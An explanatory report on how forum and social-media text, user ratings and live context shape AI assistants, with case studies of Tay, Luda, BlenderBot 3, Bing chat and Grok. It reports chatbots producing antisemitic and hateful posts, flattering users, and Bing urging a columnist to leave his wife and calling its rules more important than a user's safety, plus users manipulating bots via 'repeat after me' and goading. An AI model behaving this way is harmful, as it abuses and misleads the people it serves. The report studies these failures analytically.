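# How forum and social-media language in training data affects the character of AI assistants

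## What is register, and how does online conversation reach an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Some of that text comes from encyclopedias, news sites and books, and a good deal comes from public conversations such as Reddit threads, question-and-answer boards, comment sections and posts on X. Researchers and journalists have blamed this conversational text for assistants that insult people, flatter them or contradict themselves about who they are. Whether they are right depends on how a habit of speech gets from a forum into a chatbot's reply, which can happen in more than one way.

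### Register

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register by its situation (who takes part, whether they interact, what they are trying to do), its common linguistic features, and the functional link between the two. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are dealing with each other directly. News reports contain few of these because the reporter addresses nobody in particular. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions.

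Suppose somebody's laptop has lost its Wi-Fi connection after a system update, and the owner wants to know why.

- A forum reply: "ugh, same here. it's the driver, roll it back. and ignore the guy above telling you to reinstall everything, he has no clue"
- An encyclopedia entry: "A device driver is software through which an operating system controls hardware. Incompatible drivers are a frequent cause of lost wireless connectivity after system updates."
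- A helpdesk message: "Thank you for getting in touch, and sorry for the trouble. Please open Device Manager, select your network adapter and choose Roll Back Driver. If the connection does not return, reply to this message and we will look into it."

All three answers give the same diagnosis. The forum writer takes the asker's side and criticises a rival, which makes sense when several people are replying in front of an audience. The helpdesk writer apologises and says "we" because the company wants to keep the customer. The encyclopedia has no visible speaker. Authorship differs too. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) points out that a tweet has one known author, while a Wikipedia article has many contributors.

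Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the wording. Being in a conversation leads people to use pronouns and questions. A language model is trained only on the wording. It learns from what people wrote when they had rivals and onlookers, and a company then deploys it to talk with a single customer who has neither. Much of the suspicion about forum data comes from that mismatch.

Register also depends on the situation rather than the speaker, so forty people in a thread can all write in the same register. Forum text could therefore plausibly teach a model a manner of writing without giving it a single person to imitate.

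### From predicted text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

For conversation, the arithmetic is easy to see in DialoGPT, a Microsoft dialogue model that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained on Reddit. They joined the earlier turns of an exchange, S, to the reply that followed, T, and trained the model to raise the probability

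p(T | S) = p(xₘ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₘ) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁),

where x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the earlier turns and xₘ₊₁ to x_N are the tokens of the reply. Nothing in the formula rewards a reply for being true, useful or civil. The best-scoring model is the one that gives the highest probability to whatever a Reddit user in fact wrote next.

All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example conversations that show the replies they want. In preference training, they use judgements of which of several replies is better. One method is reinforcement learning, where the model writes replies and a score based on the judgements makes similar replies more or less likely. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without the scoring step. *The Open-domain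 Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) remarks, in discussing ChatGPT, that human feedback ties a chatbot's behaviour to the instructions its raters received.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (a middle stage on more selected text) and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total, but it comes last and focuses on how the model replies, so a large share of forum text in pretraining does not by itself determine how the finished assistant sounds.

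### Three failures and three routes

Hostility means insults, threats or contempt in a model's replies, including agreement with another speaker's insult. Sycophancy means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating them at the expense of accuracy or good advice, such as telling a user that their plan to put all of their savings into one company's shares is bold and visionary.

A persona is a set of traits, values and manner of speaking that stays recognisable across a speaker's utterances, and the assistant persona is the one a deployed model shows by default. Sutcliffe's (2024) *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* treats the three terms in its title as interchangeable because the chatbot literature uses them so loosely. Persona instability is contradiction or drift in who the model says it is and how it behaves. In *Towards a Human-like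 Open-Domain Chatbot*, Google researchers Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested chatbots, including their own Meena, for a mild form of it. They gave the chatbots the opening of a conversation in which one speaker says they like films, mostly science fiction, and is then asked for a favourite. A reply of "I don't like movies" counted as a failure to make sense.

All three failures clearly resemble posts on any busy forum, so forums are easy to blame. But online conversation can reach an assistant's reply by three routes.

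Online conversation reaches an assistant by three routes. The first is training text. The model learns to predict forum posts and keeps some of their habits. The second is the approval signal, meaning votes, likes, thumbs-up or similar ratings that developers use as a training target. A model can learn to flatter this way without ever having read a flattering forum post, because people rate flattery highly. The third is live context, the text a model reads while answering, such as its instructions, the earlier turns of the chat or a thread of posts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, called the model "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content of whatever text came before.

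Suppose a bot on a social network answers a thread full of insults with an insult of its own. It may have learned contempt in pretraining, preference training may have rewarded snappy replies, or it may have been continuing the thread in front of it, as a base model would. An observer can't tell which from the reply alone, but the fix depends on the cause. The developer would have to change the training corpus in the first case, the ratings in the second, and the instructions or the visible thread in the third.

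Increasingly demanding tests can separate the effects of live context, preference training and training text. Giving the same model the same question without the thread takes minutes, and if the insult disappears, live context was at least necessary for it. Testing the effect of preference training requires access to the model from before and after that training. A clean test of the training text requires changing the text and retraining the model with everything else fixed, which outsiders can afford only for small models.

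The routes also overlap. Training text nearly always supplies the ability to insult, since a model trained on text without insults could hardly produce one. Blaming the data for an incident requires showing that it also supplied the tendency, so that the assistant would have behaved this way even without a hostile thread to continue or training that rewarded high ratings.

When training data are open, an easier way to gather evidence is to count phrases in them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts set phrases separately in two pretraining corpora (the Pile, at about 383 billion tokens, and Dolma, at about 2.6 trillion), a fine-tuning mixture and a preference mixture. A phrase that is rare in pretraining and common in fine-tuning was probably introduced late in training. The paper describes two limits of this method. The preference counts cover both chosen and rejected replies, so they show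 that a phrase is present but not that the training favoured it. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the mixture that OLMo 2 was trained on.

### How much conversation models have received

Early neural chatbots were trained on little besides online conversation. To train DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues used Reddit comment chains from 2005 to 2017, treating each path from an opening post to a final reply as one example. This gave them 147 million exchanges totaling 1.8 billion words. These exchanges are often reported as 147 million threads, but one branching thread yields many paths. The researchers compared DialoGPT with PersonalityChat, a Microsoft model trained on Twitter and already used in a commercial service.

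A few months later, Adiwardana and colleagues introduced Meena, which they trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation from platforms they did not name. Facebook's first BlenderBot was larger still. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes 1.5 billion Reddit comments totaling 56.8 billion tokens, or about 38 tokens per comment. Its developers acknowledged that the comments came from group discussions rather than two-way conversations, and that a model can pick up toxic language from the people it mimics. They then fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of dialogues that they had paid crowdworkers to write.

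After that, developers mixed conversation with other kinds of text. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Google's model of that name, reports that 50% of the pretraining data was dialogue from public forums and another 12.5% came from programming sites, including question-and-answer boards. The developers chose this mix to improve the model's dialogue.

Reddit influenced GPT-2's training data in a different way. OpenAI collected 8 million web pages from links that Reddit users had posted, keeping a page only if its link had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's net score of votes. Because the votes were a filter and not a training target, this report counts them as shaping the training text rather than as an approval signal. The model learned from pages that Reddit users liked, which were not necessarily written like Reddit posts.

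Developers now train mostly on general web crawls, so the share of forum text depends on what the web contains. Biber, Egbert and Davies, in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, had four people classify each of 48,571 web documents. Interactive discussion made up 6.4% of the documents, and nearly all of it came from discussion forums and question-and-answer forums. Raters agreed on this category more than on any other. The figure understates how much conversation the web contains, because the study classified pages with reader comments by their main text alone, and 33% of narrative pages and 37% of opinion pages had comments. The sample also left out private social media.

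*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) provides a count by tokens. It uses the deduplicated English part of HPLT v2, a web corpus drawn from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. An automatic classifier labelled the texts by register, and the researchers used those labels to train a separate small model on each kind of text.

| Register | Typical documents | Tokens available (billions) |
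|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
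| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Discussion is about 11% of the sum, though this figure is rough because a document can carry more than one label. Its 314 billion tokens are more than five times the text of all the comments BlenderBot learned to produce.

Some recent open models have published figures for the share of forum text in their training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists Reddit at 7.16 billion of 59.85 billion tokens, or 11.9%, second only to a filtered web crawl. The models in that paper are small research models with at most 2.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

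Olmo 3 is the more telling case because the share of forum text in its training data is hard to find even though its developers publish nearly everything. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1% of the pretraining mix, or 4.51 trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl. The developers sorted this text by topic and quality but not by format, so a forum thread about cars is grouped with a car review. Even if only 4% of it were discussion, that would be about 180 billion tokens.

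Reddit turns up in Olmo 3 in two less visible places. The quality filter's examples of good text came partly from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so the filter may favour pages that read like a patient Reddit explanation. And 5.9% of the main midtraining mix is a synthetic question-and-answer set called "Reddit To Flashcards", which may carry the forum's knowledge but little of its manner. A count of tokens "from Reddit" can therefore understate Reddit's influence on style by missing the filter's effect, or overstate it by including the flashcards.

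Public evidence of how online conversation reaches commercial assistants comes mostly from contracts and privacy settings. Google and Reddit announced in February 2024 that Google would get access to Reddit's data interface for uses including training. In its stock-market filing that month, Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million in total over two to three years. OpenAI announced its own agreement with Reddit in May 2024 and emphasised bringing recent Reddit content into ChatGPT, which is live context more than training text. X uses public posts to train Grok unless users opt out, and Grok can also search posts while it answers, so the same post may reach it both ways. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

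OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (the developer of Grok) do not publish what share of their current models' pretraining text comes from forums or social media, how much of that text their filters remove, or how much weight they give user ratings in preference training.

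## What went wrong in deployed chatbots, and was the training data to blame?

Companies publish so little about their training data that people who blame online conversation mostly argue from incidents in which a chatbot insulted, threatened or alarmed its users. Five incidents between 2016 and 2025 left enough of a record to examine, but the most detailed account of each came from the company that built the chatbot, and a company would much rather blame a few attackers or a line of code than the text its whole product depends on. Critics, however, tend to blame the data for any output that resembles what a rude person might write.

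### Tay, 2016

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a young American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people between 18 and 24. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was trained on anonymised public data and would get smarter the more people talked to it. Tay recorded its conversations to adapt its replies to each person. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since a similar bot called Xiaoice had already talked with 15 million people on the Chinese network Weibo.

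Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay less than a day after launching it. Users had got it to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust, and it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

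Some of the tweets were copied directly from users, who had discovered that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they wrote next under its own name. These tweets are the simplest example of live context. They aren't evidence about the training data, because a bot trained on entirely different text could have posted the same words. Outsiders never learned whether Microsoft had built the function in or whether Tay had picked it up from conversation.

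The tweets that nobody dictated are harder to explain. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive remarks of its own. At the time, the Guardian reported an example from an otherwise ordinary chat. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay may have drawn this from messages other users sent that day, or the material may have been in the public data from the start. Microsoft did not publish how often it updated Tay or with what data, so nobody outside the company could check.

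BBC's *Tay* took Microsoft's apology to mean that Tay's views came from nurture and not nature. That distinction doesn't help much here, because whatever "nature" a chatbot has also comes from text that other people wrote. It would be more useful to know whether the text behind Tay's views arrived before or after the launch. If it arrived after, developers can prevent a repeat by not training on users' messages as they come in. If it was there before, they have to change the corpus. Microsoft's response doesn't show which it was, because the company took Tay offline and, apart from a brief accidental return a week later, kept it offline.

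### Luda, 2021

Five years later, a South Korean chatbot called Luda (also spelled Iruda), which played a 20-year-old student on Facebook Messenger, began insulting minorities. Its developer, the start-up Scatter Lab, defended it by saying that it did not work like Tay. Chief executive Kim Jong-youn told reporters that Luda did not immediately train on users' conversations, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. If so, the users who complained about the insults had not taught Luda to make them.

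Scatter Lab had another source, an app called Science of Love that it had run since 2016. The app analysed people's messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to estimate how fond their partners were of them. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) gives the privacy regulator's count as 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people. Most of the people whose conversations shaped Luda were young couples, according to another story in the AI Incident Database.

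Luda used these messages more directly than a language model would. When a user wrote something, it searched a database of stored replies and sent back one that seemed to fit. According to a Korean analysis of the regulator's ruling by the law firm Shin & Kim (2021), this database held KakaoTalk messages that Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised. The regulator counted about 100 million stored sentences, taken from women in their twenties. So when a user brought up lesbians and Luda answered "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy", it was very probably repeating a message that a real person had sent to someone they trusted.

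This makes Luda the best of the five cases for blaming the source text. The word that prompted the reply was neutral, and Luda wasn't continuing a thread full of insults. But the source was private chat between couples, so the case isn't evidence against forums in particular, and if anything it suggests that people express contempt in private too. The database also explains only where the words came from, not why the system ranked that message above milder ones. Some of Luda's other failures did depend on the live conversation, since a number of male users deliberately steered it into sexual exchanges.

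Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that in April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law, not for hate speech. It was the first time the regulator had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminately processing personal information. Users of Science of Love had agreed that Scatter Lab could use their messages for "developing new services", but the regulator held that this wording was too vague to count as consent to their use in a chatbot.

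Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reports that Scatter Lab decided to discard both the database and the model trained on it. By August 2021 the company was working on a comeback, which Kim discussed with Chae (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. Luda returned in 2022 with a model that composed its own replies. The company's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, later told Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, that it had "built new anonymization processes, brought in external experts and redefined the product". Because Scatter Lab changed the data, the way the bot produced its replies and the checks around it all at once, we cannot tell from the new Luda's behavior which changes mattered.

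### BlenderBot 3, 2022

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, cite Tay as a warning about hostile users, and they chose not to update the model while it was running. Meta would collect and filter conversations, then retrain the model later in large batches. Users could influence the replies in their own chats, partly through notes the bot stored about them, but could not teach it something it would then say to a stranger. Learning from other users during deployment therefore cannot explain what BlenderBot 3 said, though it remains a possible explanation for Tay's replies.

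The base model was OPT-175B, which Meta had pretrained on roughly 180 billion tokens, including Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about twenty sets of questions and dialogues, many of them written by paid crowdworkers. The finished bot could search the web. A separate classifier checked each user message and draft reply, and if it flagged either as unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

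Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that BlenderBot 3 was repeating stereotypes about Jewish people and expressing doubt that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, responded in an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. The original post, from a few days earlier, gives 0.16%.

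Both figures depend on users choosing to press a button. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later had crowdworkers judge about 13,000 messages from the trial, with three voting on each. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, about eleven times the rate at which users had flagged them, so the flags missed most of the inappropriate messages. They also rated as good nearly half of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

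Xu and colleagues also used the safety classifier to label conversations as adversarial if it had flagged more than 5% of their messages. In the adversarial chats, 23% of the users' messages and 2.4% of the bot's were inappropriate. In the rest, the figures were 4.8% and 0.59%. The bot was thus about four times as likely to send an inappropriate message in an adversarial chat. The researchers conclude that most of its unsafe replies resulted from users goading it or being abusive themselves. Applying their rates to all the bot's messages supports this, but not by a wide margin: there would be about 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial chats and 12,000 in the others, where the classifier had found little or no provocation.

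Reddit may partly explain those 12,000. *OPT (2022)*, Meta's paper on the base model, describes a test in which a model continues the opening of a sentence and a program scores the continuation for toxicity. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than OpenAI's Davinci or Google's PaLM, and Meta's researchers wrote that they suspected the unmoderated social-media text in its corpus. The test doesn't confirm this, because the three models differ in many ways besides how much social media they were trained on. All three also produced more toxic text when the opening was more toxic, which is evidence that live context matters too.

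The remark about Biden has even more possible sources: the pretraining text, a web page the bot had just found, or a user's leading question. Meta let users click on any reply to see which search results had gone into it, so somebody could have traced individual replies, but the published analysis only counts bad replies by kind.

Meta tested what would have happened if it had copied Tay's design. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate everything people typed during the trial. A model trained to predict crowdworkers' judgements rated 79.0% of the chatbot's replies as good, down from 82.9%. When they trained the chatbot to imitate the bot's side of the conversations instead, the figure was 84.2%. The effect was stronger in a benchmark that Shuster and colleagues describe, where the error rate after training was 4% if all the users were helpful and 31% if half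 of them were trolls. These results show that learning from unfiltered users makes a chatbot worse, but they don't prove that Tay learned its insults from users.

Meta retrained the safety classifier on messages from the trial. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in those conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. Xu and colleagues point out that the old score was bound to be low, because the only unsafe replies users saw were ones the old classifier had missed. Meta also trained an improved model, BlenderBot 3x, on the trial's good and bad replies. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

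### Bing chat, 2023

Microsoft began testing a chat function for its search engine Bing in February 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft later identified as an early version of GPT-4, and it read web pages while it answered. Neither company has published what the model was trained on.

Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes a chatbot that could turn aggressive or get stuck in loops. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

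Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, tentatively attributed the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions to two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. GeekWire reported that the post went up the evening before Roose's column appeared, so it was not a response to the column.

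The remark about tone could explain why the length of a chat mattered. In a long chat, the context includes the model's own earlier replies. If the model takes its tone from that context, one slightly odd answer makes another more likely, and after fifteen turns the model may be mirroring itself more than the user.

Reflecting the user's tone doesn't explain everything that the bot did. Roose had started by asking it to imagine its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung, but he had not told the bot that he loved it. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the bot gave him advice about rakes and then went back to saying that it loved him. In another exchange that circulated widely, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The bot insisted that the year was still 2022, and after the user had patiently corrected it several times, it called the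 user rude and asked for an apology.

The *Avatar* exchange reads much like two people arguing on a forum about the date. The model may well have learned from such arguments, but the resemblance doesn't show that they gave it the tendency to start one with a customer. Showing that would require comparisons that no one outside Microsoft and OpenAI could run.

To fix the bot's behavior, Microsoft limited chats to six turns. It also announced a switch that let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. The limit did not change the model or its training data, so if it worked, the length of the live context must have mattered. But shorter chats also gave people less time to provoke the bot, and Microsoft did not publish how often the bot misbehaved before and after the change. The only satisfaction figure in the first-week post was that 71% of ratings were positive. This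 figure would not have reflected the problem, because people rated single answers and most of them never had a long conversation.

### Grok, July 2025

Of these chatbots, Grok has the closest link to social media. It is trained on posts from X and can search them, and it has an X account that replies when people tag it in a thread, using the thread as context.

On July 8, 2025, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. It wrongly named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a phrase that antisemites use when they come across a Jewish name. CBS News reported that when someone then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question." By the end of the day it was also calling itself "MechaHitler",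 after a video game character.

xAI published its explanation at the end of that week. An update late on July 7 had brought back some old instructions that developers had retired but not deleted, and these stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the three lines that xAI held responsible:

- The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
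- The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and went on to ask it not to repeat what the post already contained.

xAI explained that these lines had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, put the new instructions online. It also made a broader claim, quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

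There is good evidence that the instructions mattered. xAI said it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed instructions and checked what changed, but it did not publish the results. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters ran a similar test, asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different dates, and the answers changed with the instructions. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok refused to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the May instructions. The test covered political opinions but not praise for Hitler.

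The three lines were not the only possible cause. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the previous weekend xAI had also instructed Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on July 8 as well. Because the company reversed both changes on the same day, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

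Some of Grok's posts don't fit xAI's account well. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes one from July 5, two days before the update, in which Grok wrote about the supposed influence of Jewish "overrepresentation" in Hollywood. That post was much milder than the ones about Hitler, but it drew on the same kind of material when the three lines were not supposed to be active. Axios also quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was nothing new. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since many of those uses could have come on July 8 itself.

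A more serious objection is that Grok made Nazi references "even without being prompted to do so in some cases", according to Engadget. eWeek reports that the remark about the surname came in reply to a plain request to identify someone. If Grok had only been reflecting the tone of hateful posts, it should have answered that request neutrally.

But even when a question was neutral, the other text Grok was reading may not have been. CBS News reports that, according to several X users, Grok appeared to be taking its information about "Steinberg" from far-right troll accounts, so it may have been reflecting the tone of posts that the person asking had never seen. The first of the three lines also encouraged it to be offensive whatever the thread was like. The unprompted posts are therefore stronger evidence against Elon Musk's July 9 explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts",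 than against xAI's.

A week later, the newer Grok 4 gave an unusually clear example of text reaching a chatbot through search. When users asked for its surname, it answered "MechaHitler". Willison reports from xAI's statement that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found people joking about what Grok had called itself the week before. xAI fixed this by instructing the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The company could identify the text that the answer came from, and the model had not needed to learn anything from that text in training.

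None of this evidence shows that the underlying model had nothing to do with the July 8 posts. Removing the three lines stopped the behaviour, which shows that the lines were necessary, but not that they would have been enough with any other model. The instructions did not mention Jews, surnames or Hitler, so the phrase "every damn time" had to come from somewhere else, and both Grok's training text and the posts it was reading contain many possible sources. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. The Combat Antisemitism Movement (2025), a campaign group, blamed the training on posts from X. Hall's explanation applies to nearly every chatbot, however, and most of them did not produce similar posts at the time. To test the campaign group's explanation, xAI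 would have to run the same instructions on the same threads with a model trained without posts from X.

Post-training may have contributed too. A Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News found that xAI told the people who trained Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". That could plausibly have made the model more provocative, but nobody has measured whether it did. Grok called one of its posts an error "from an earlier model iteration" and its use of the name MechaHitler "pure satire", but these explanations don't help explain what went wrong, because they are predicted text like the rest of its output.

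*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers Grok's everyday behaviour in about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads between March and October 2025. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all 366 and found that Grok was rarely toxic without prompting. Users had usually asked it to play a character or sworn at it first. In one thread, a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then called Grok a slur. Grok swore throughout its reply, which correctly explained the role of muscle proteins.

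This is the behaviour that the second instruction asks for, yet the researchers found it across seven months, not just during the 16 hours. Their study doesn't establish how strong the habit is, because they did not count how often people swore at Grok and got a polite answer. It is also a poor guide to July 8. xAI had deleted many of the worst posts, so the researchers warn that their toxicity rate is a lower bound. The classifier flagged no "identity attacks" in the dataset, although the period includes the day when Grok recommended Hitler. Deletion probably accounts for part of that, but programs also have difficulty recognising "every damn time" as antisemitic when none of the three words is offensive.

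### How strong the evidence is

The company did not trace the failure to approval signals in any of the five cases. The best-known failure that was traced to them is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. In the table, evidence is strong if somebody can trace particular replies to particular text, moderate if the behaviour varied with the suspected cause, and weak if it rests on a resemblance, a suspicion or the company's word.

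| Case | Route | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, tweets that users dictated | Live context | Strong |
| Tay, other offensive tweets | Training text, from before or after the launch | Weak |
| Luda | Training text, from private messages | Strong |
| BlenderBot 3 | Live context | Moderate |
| BlenderBot 3 | Training text, including Reddit | Weak |
| Bing chat | Live context | Weak |
| Grok, posts of July 8 | Live context, mainly instructions | Moderate |
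| Grok, posts of July 8 | Training text, including posts from X | Weak |
| Grok 4, "MechaHitler" as a surname | Live context, through web search | Strong |

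## Do models trained on forum replies copy the forum's hostility?

Small open models are a better test than the chatbot incidents because researchers can compare a model's replies with the human conversation it was trained on.

In an early comparison of training data and model replies, *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran a classifier for offensive language over several collections of conversation. It flagged 3.63% of messages from Twitter and 4.50% of comments from political discussions on Reddit, but only 0.13% of messages in technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system. They then trained two small dialogue models on the Twitter messages. When the models picked words at random in proportion to their probability (sampling), 4.06% of one model's replies and 3.60% of the other's were offensive, close to the rate in the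 Twitter data.

The researchers also tried beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole. The rates fell to 0.21% and 0.48%, although the models had not changed. Any particular insult is probably less likely than a bland reply like "I don't know", so beam search rarely picks one. A model can therefore learn how often people on a platform are offensive without its replies reflecting that rate. These counts are rough, since the classifier mistook Ubuntu users' talk of "killing" a process for hate speech, and the researchers had to correct it by hand.

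### Agreeing with somebody else's insult

Counting offensive messages misses replies that are hostile only because of what they answer. "I know, right?" is friendly in reply to a complaint about the weather but hostile in reply to a post that calls immigrants vermin. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built a dataset, ToxiChat, to measure this kind of hostility.

The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half of them from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with a reputation for toxicity. They chose 1,000 threads at random and the other 1,000 because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. To each thread they added one reply by DialoGPT and one by GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. Their prompt for GPT-3 described the thread as a conversation between several people on Reddit. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each comment was offensive,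 and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment.

Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 also agreed more often with offensive comments, at almost twice the rate for safe ones. Both models were less offensive than the Reddit users overall. Crowdworkers marked 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies as offensive and 389 of GPT-3's.

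The crowdworkers often disagreed about stance. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance. For the chatbots' replies, the stance score was only 0.18, perhaps because about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context. Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as agreeing if two of the five workers thought so. These combined labels closely matched those that one of their own annotators had carefully given to 40 threads.

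The choice of threads is a bigger problem for the 41.62% figure. Of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment, 90.7% were offensive themselves, so by choosing threads that ended offensively, the researchers probably collected extra replies of this kind. But they also ran their classifiers over 5 million threads and found the same pattern in each of six months, with users about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The stance classifier was poor at recognising agreement, so they counted only its confident predictions.

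### Who bothers to reply

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the replies are a biased sample of what readers think. Suppose a share a of the readers agree with a comment, that they reply at a rate r, and that everyone else replies at a rate s. Then

share of replies that agree = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·s).

If readers who agree with a comment are as likely to reply as readers who don't, the replies reflect the readers' views. But suppose that 1,000 people read a comment insulting immigrants and only 100 of them agree with it. If one in ten of those 100 people writes a reply, and one in sixty of the other 900 does, the thread gets 10 replies that agree and 15 that don't. So 40% of the replies agree with the comment, although only 10% of its readers do.

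A model trained on forum replies inherits a bias toward the people who chose to reply, because readers who scrolled past left no text to learn from. More Reddit data wouldn't help, because those readers are missing from every thread. A chatbot also has to answer every message, so it applies the habits of the few who replied even to comments that most people would have ignored.

The explanation is plausible, but ToxiChat can't confirm it because nobody knows what the silent readers thought. Offensive comments may instead appear most often in communities where most readers agree with them. The model would learn the same thing either way, because the replies are the same.

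Reddit is the most likely source of DialoGPT's habit of agreeing, but its role in GPT-3's is less clear. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern despite learning mostly from other text, but it was prompted to continue what it was told was a Reddit thread. Its agreement may therefore have come partly from the prompt, which could have led it to imitate Reddit users.

### Why removing swear words did so little

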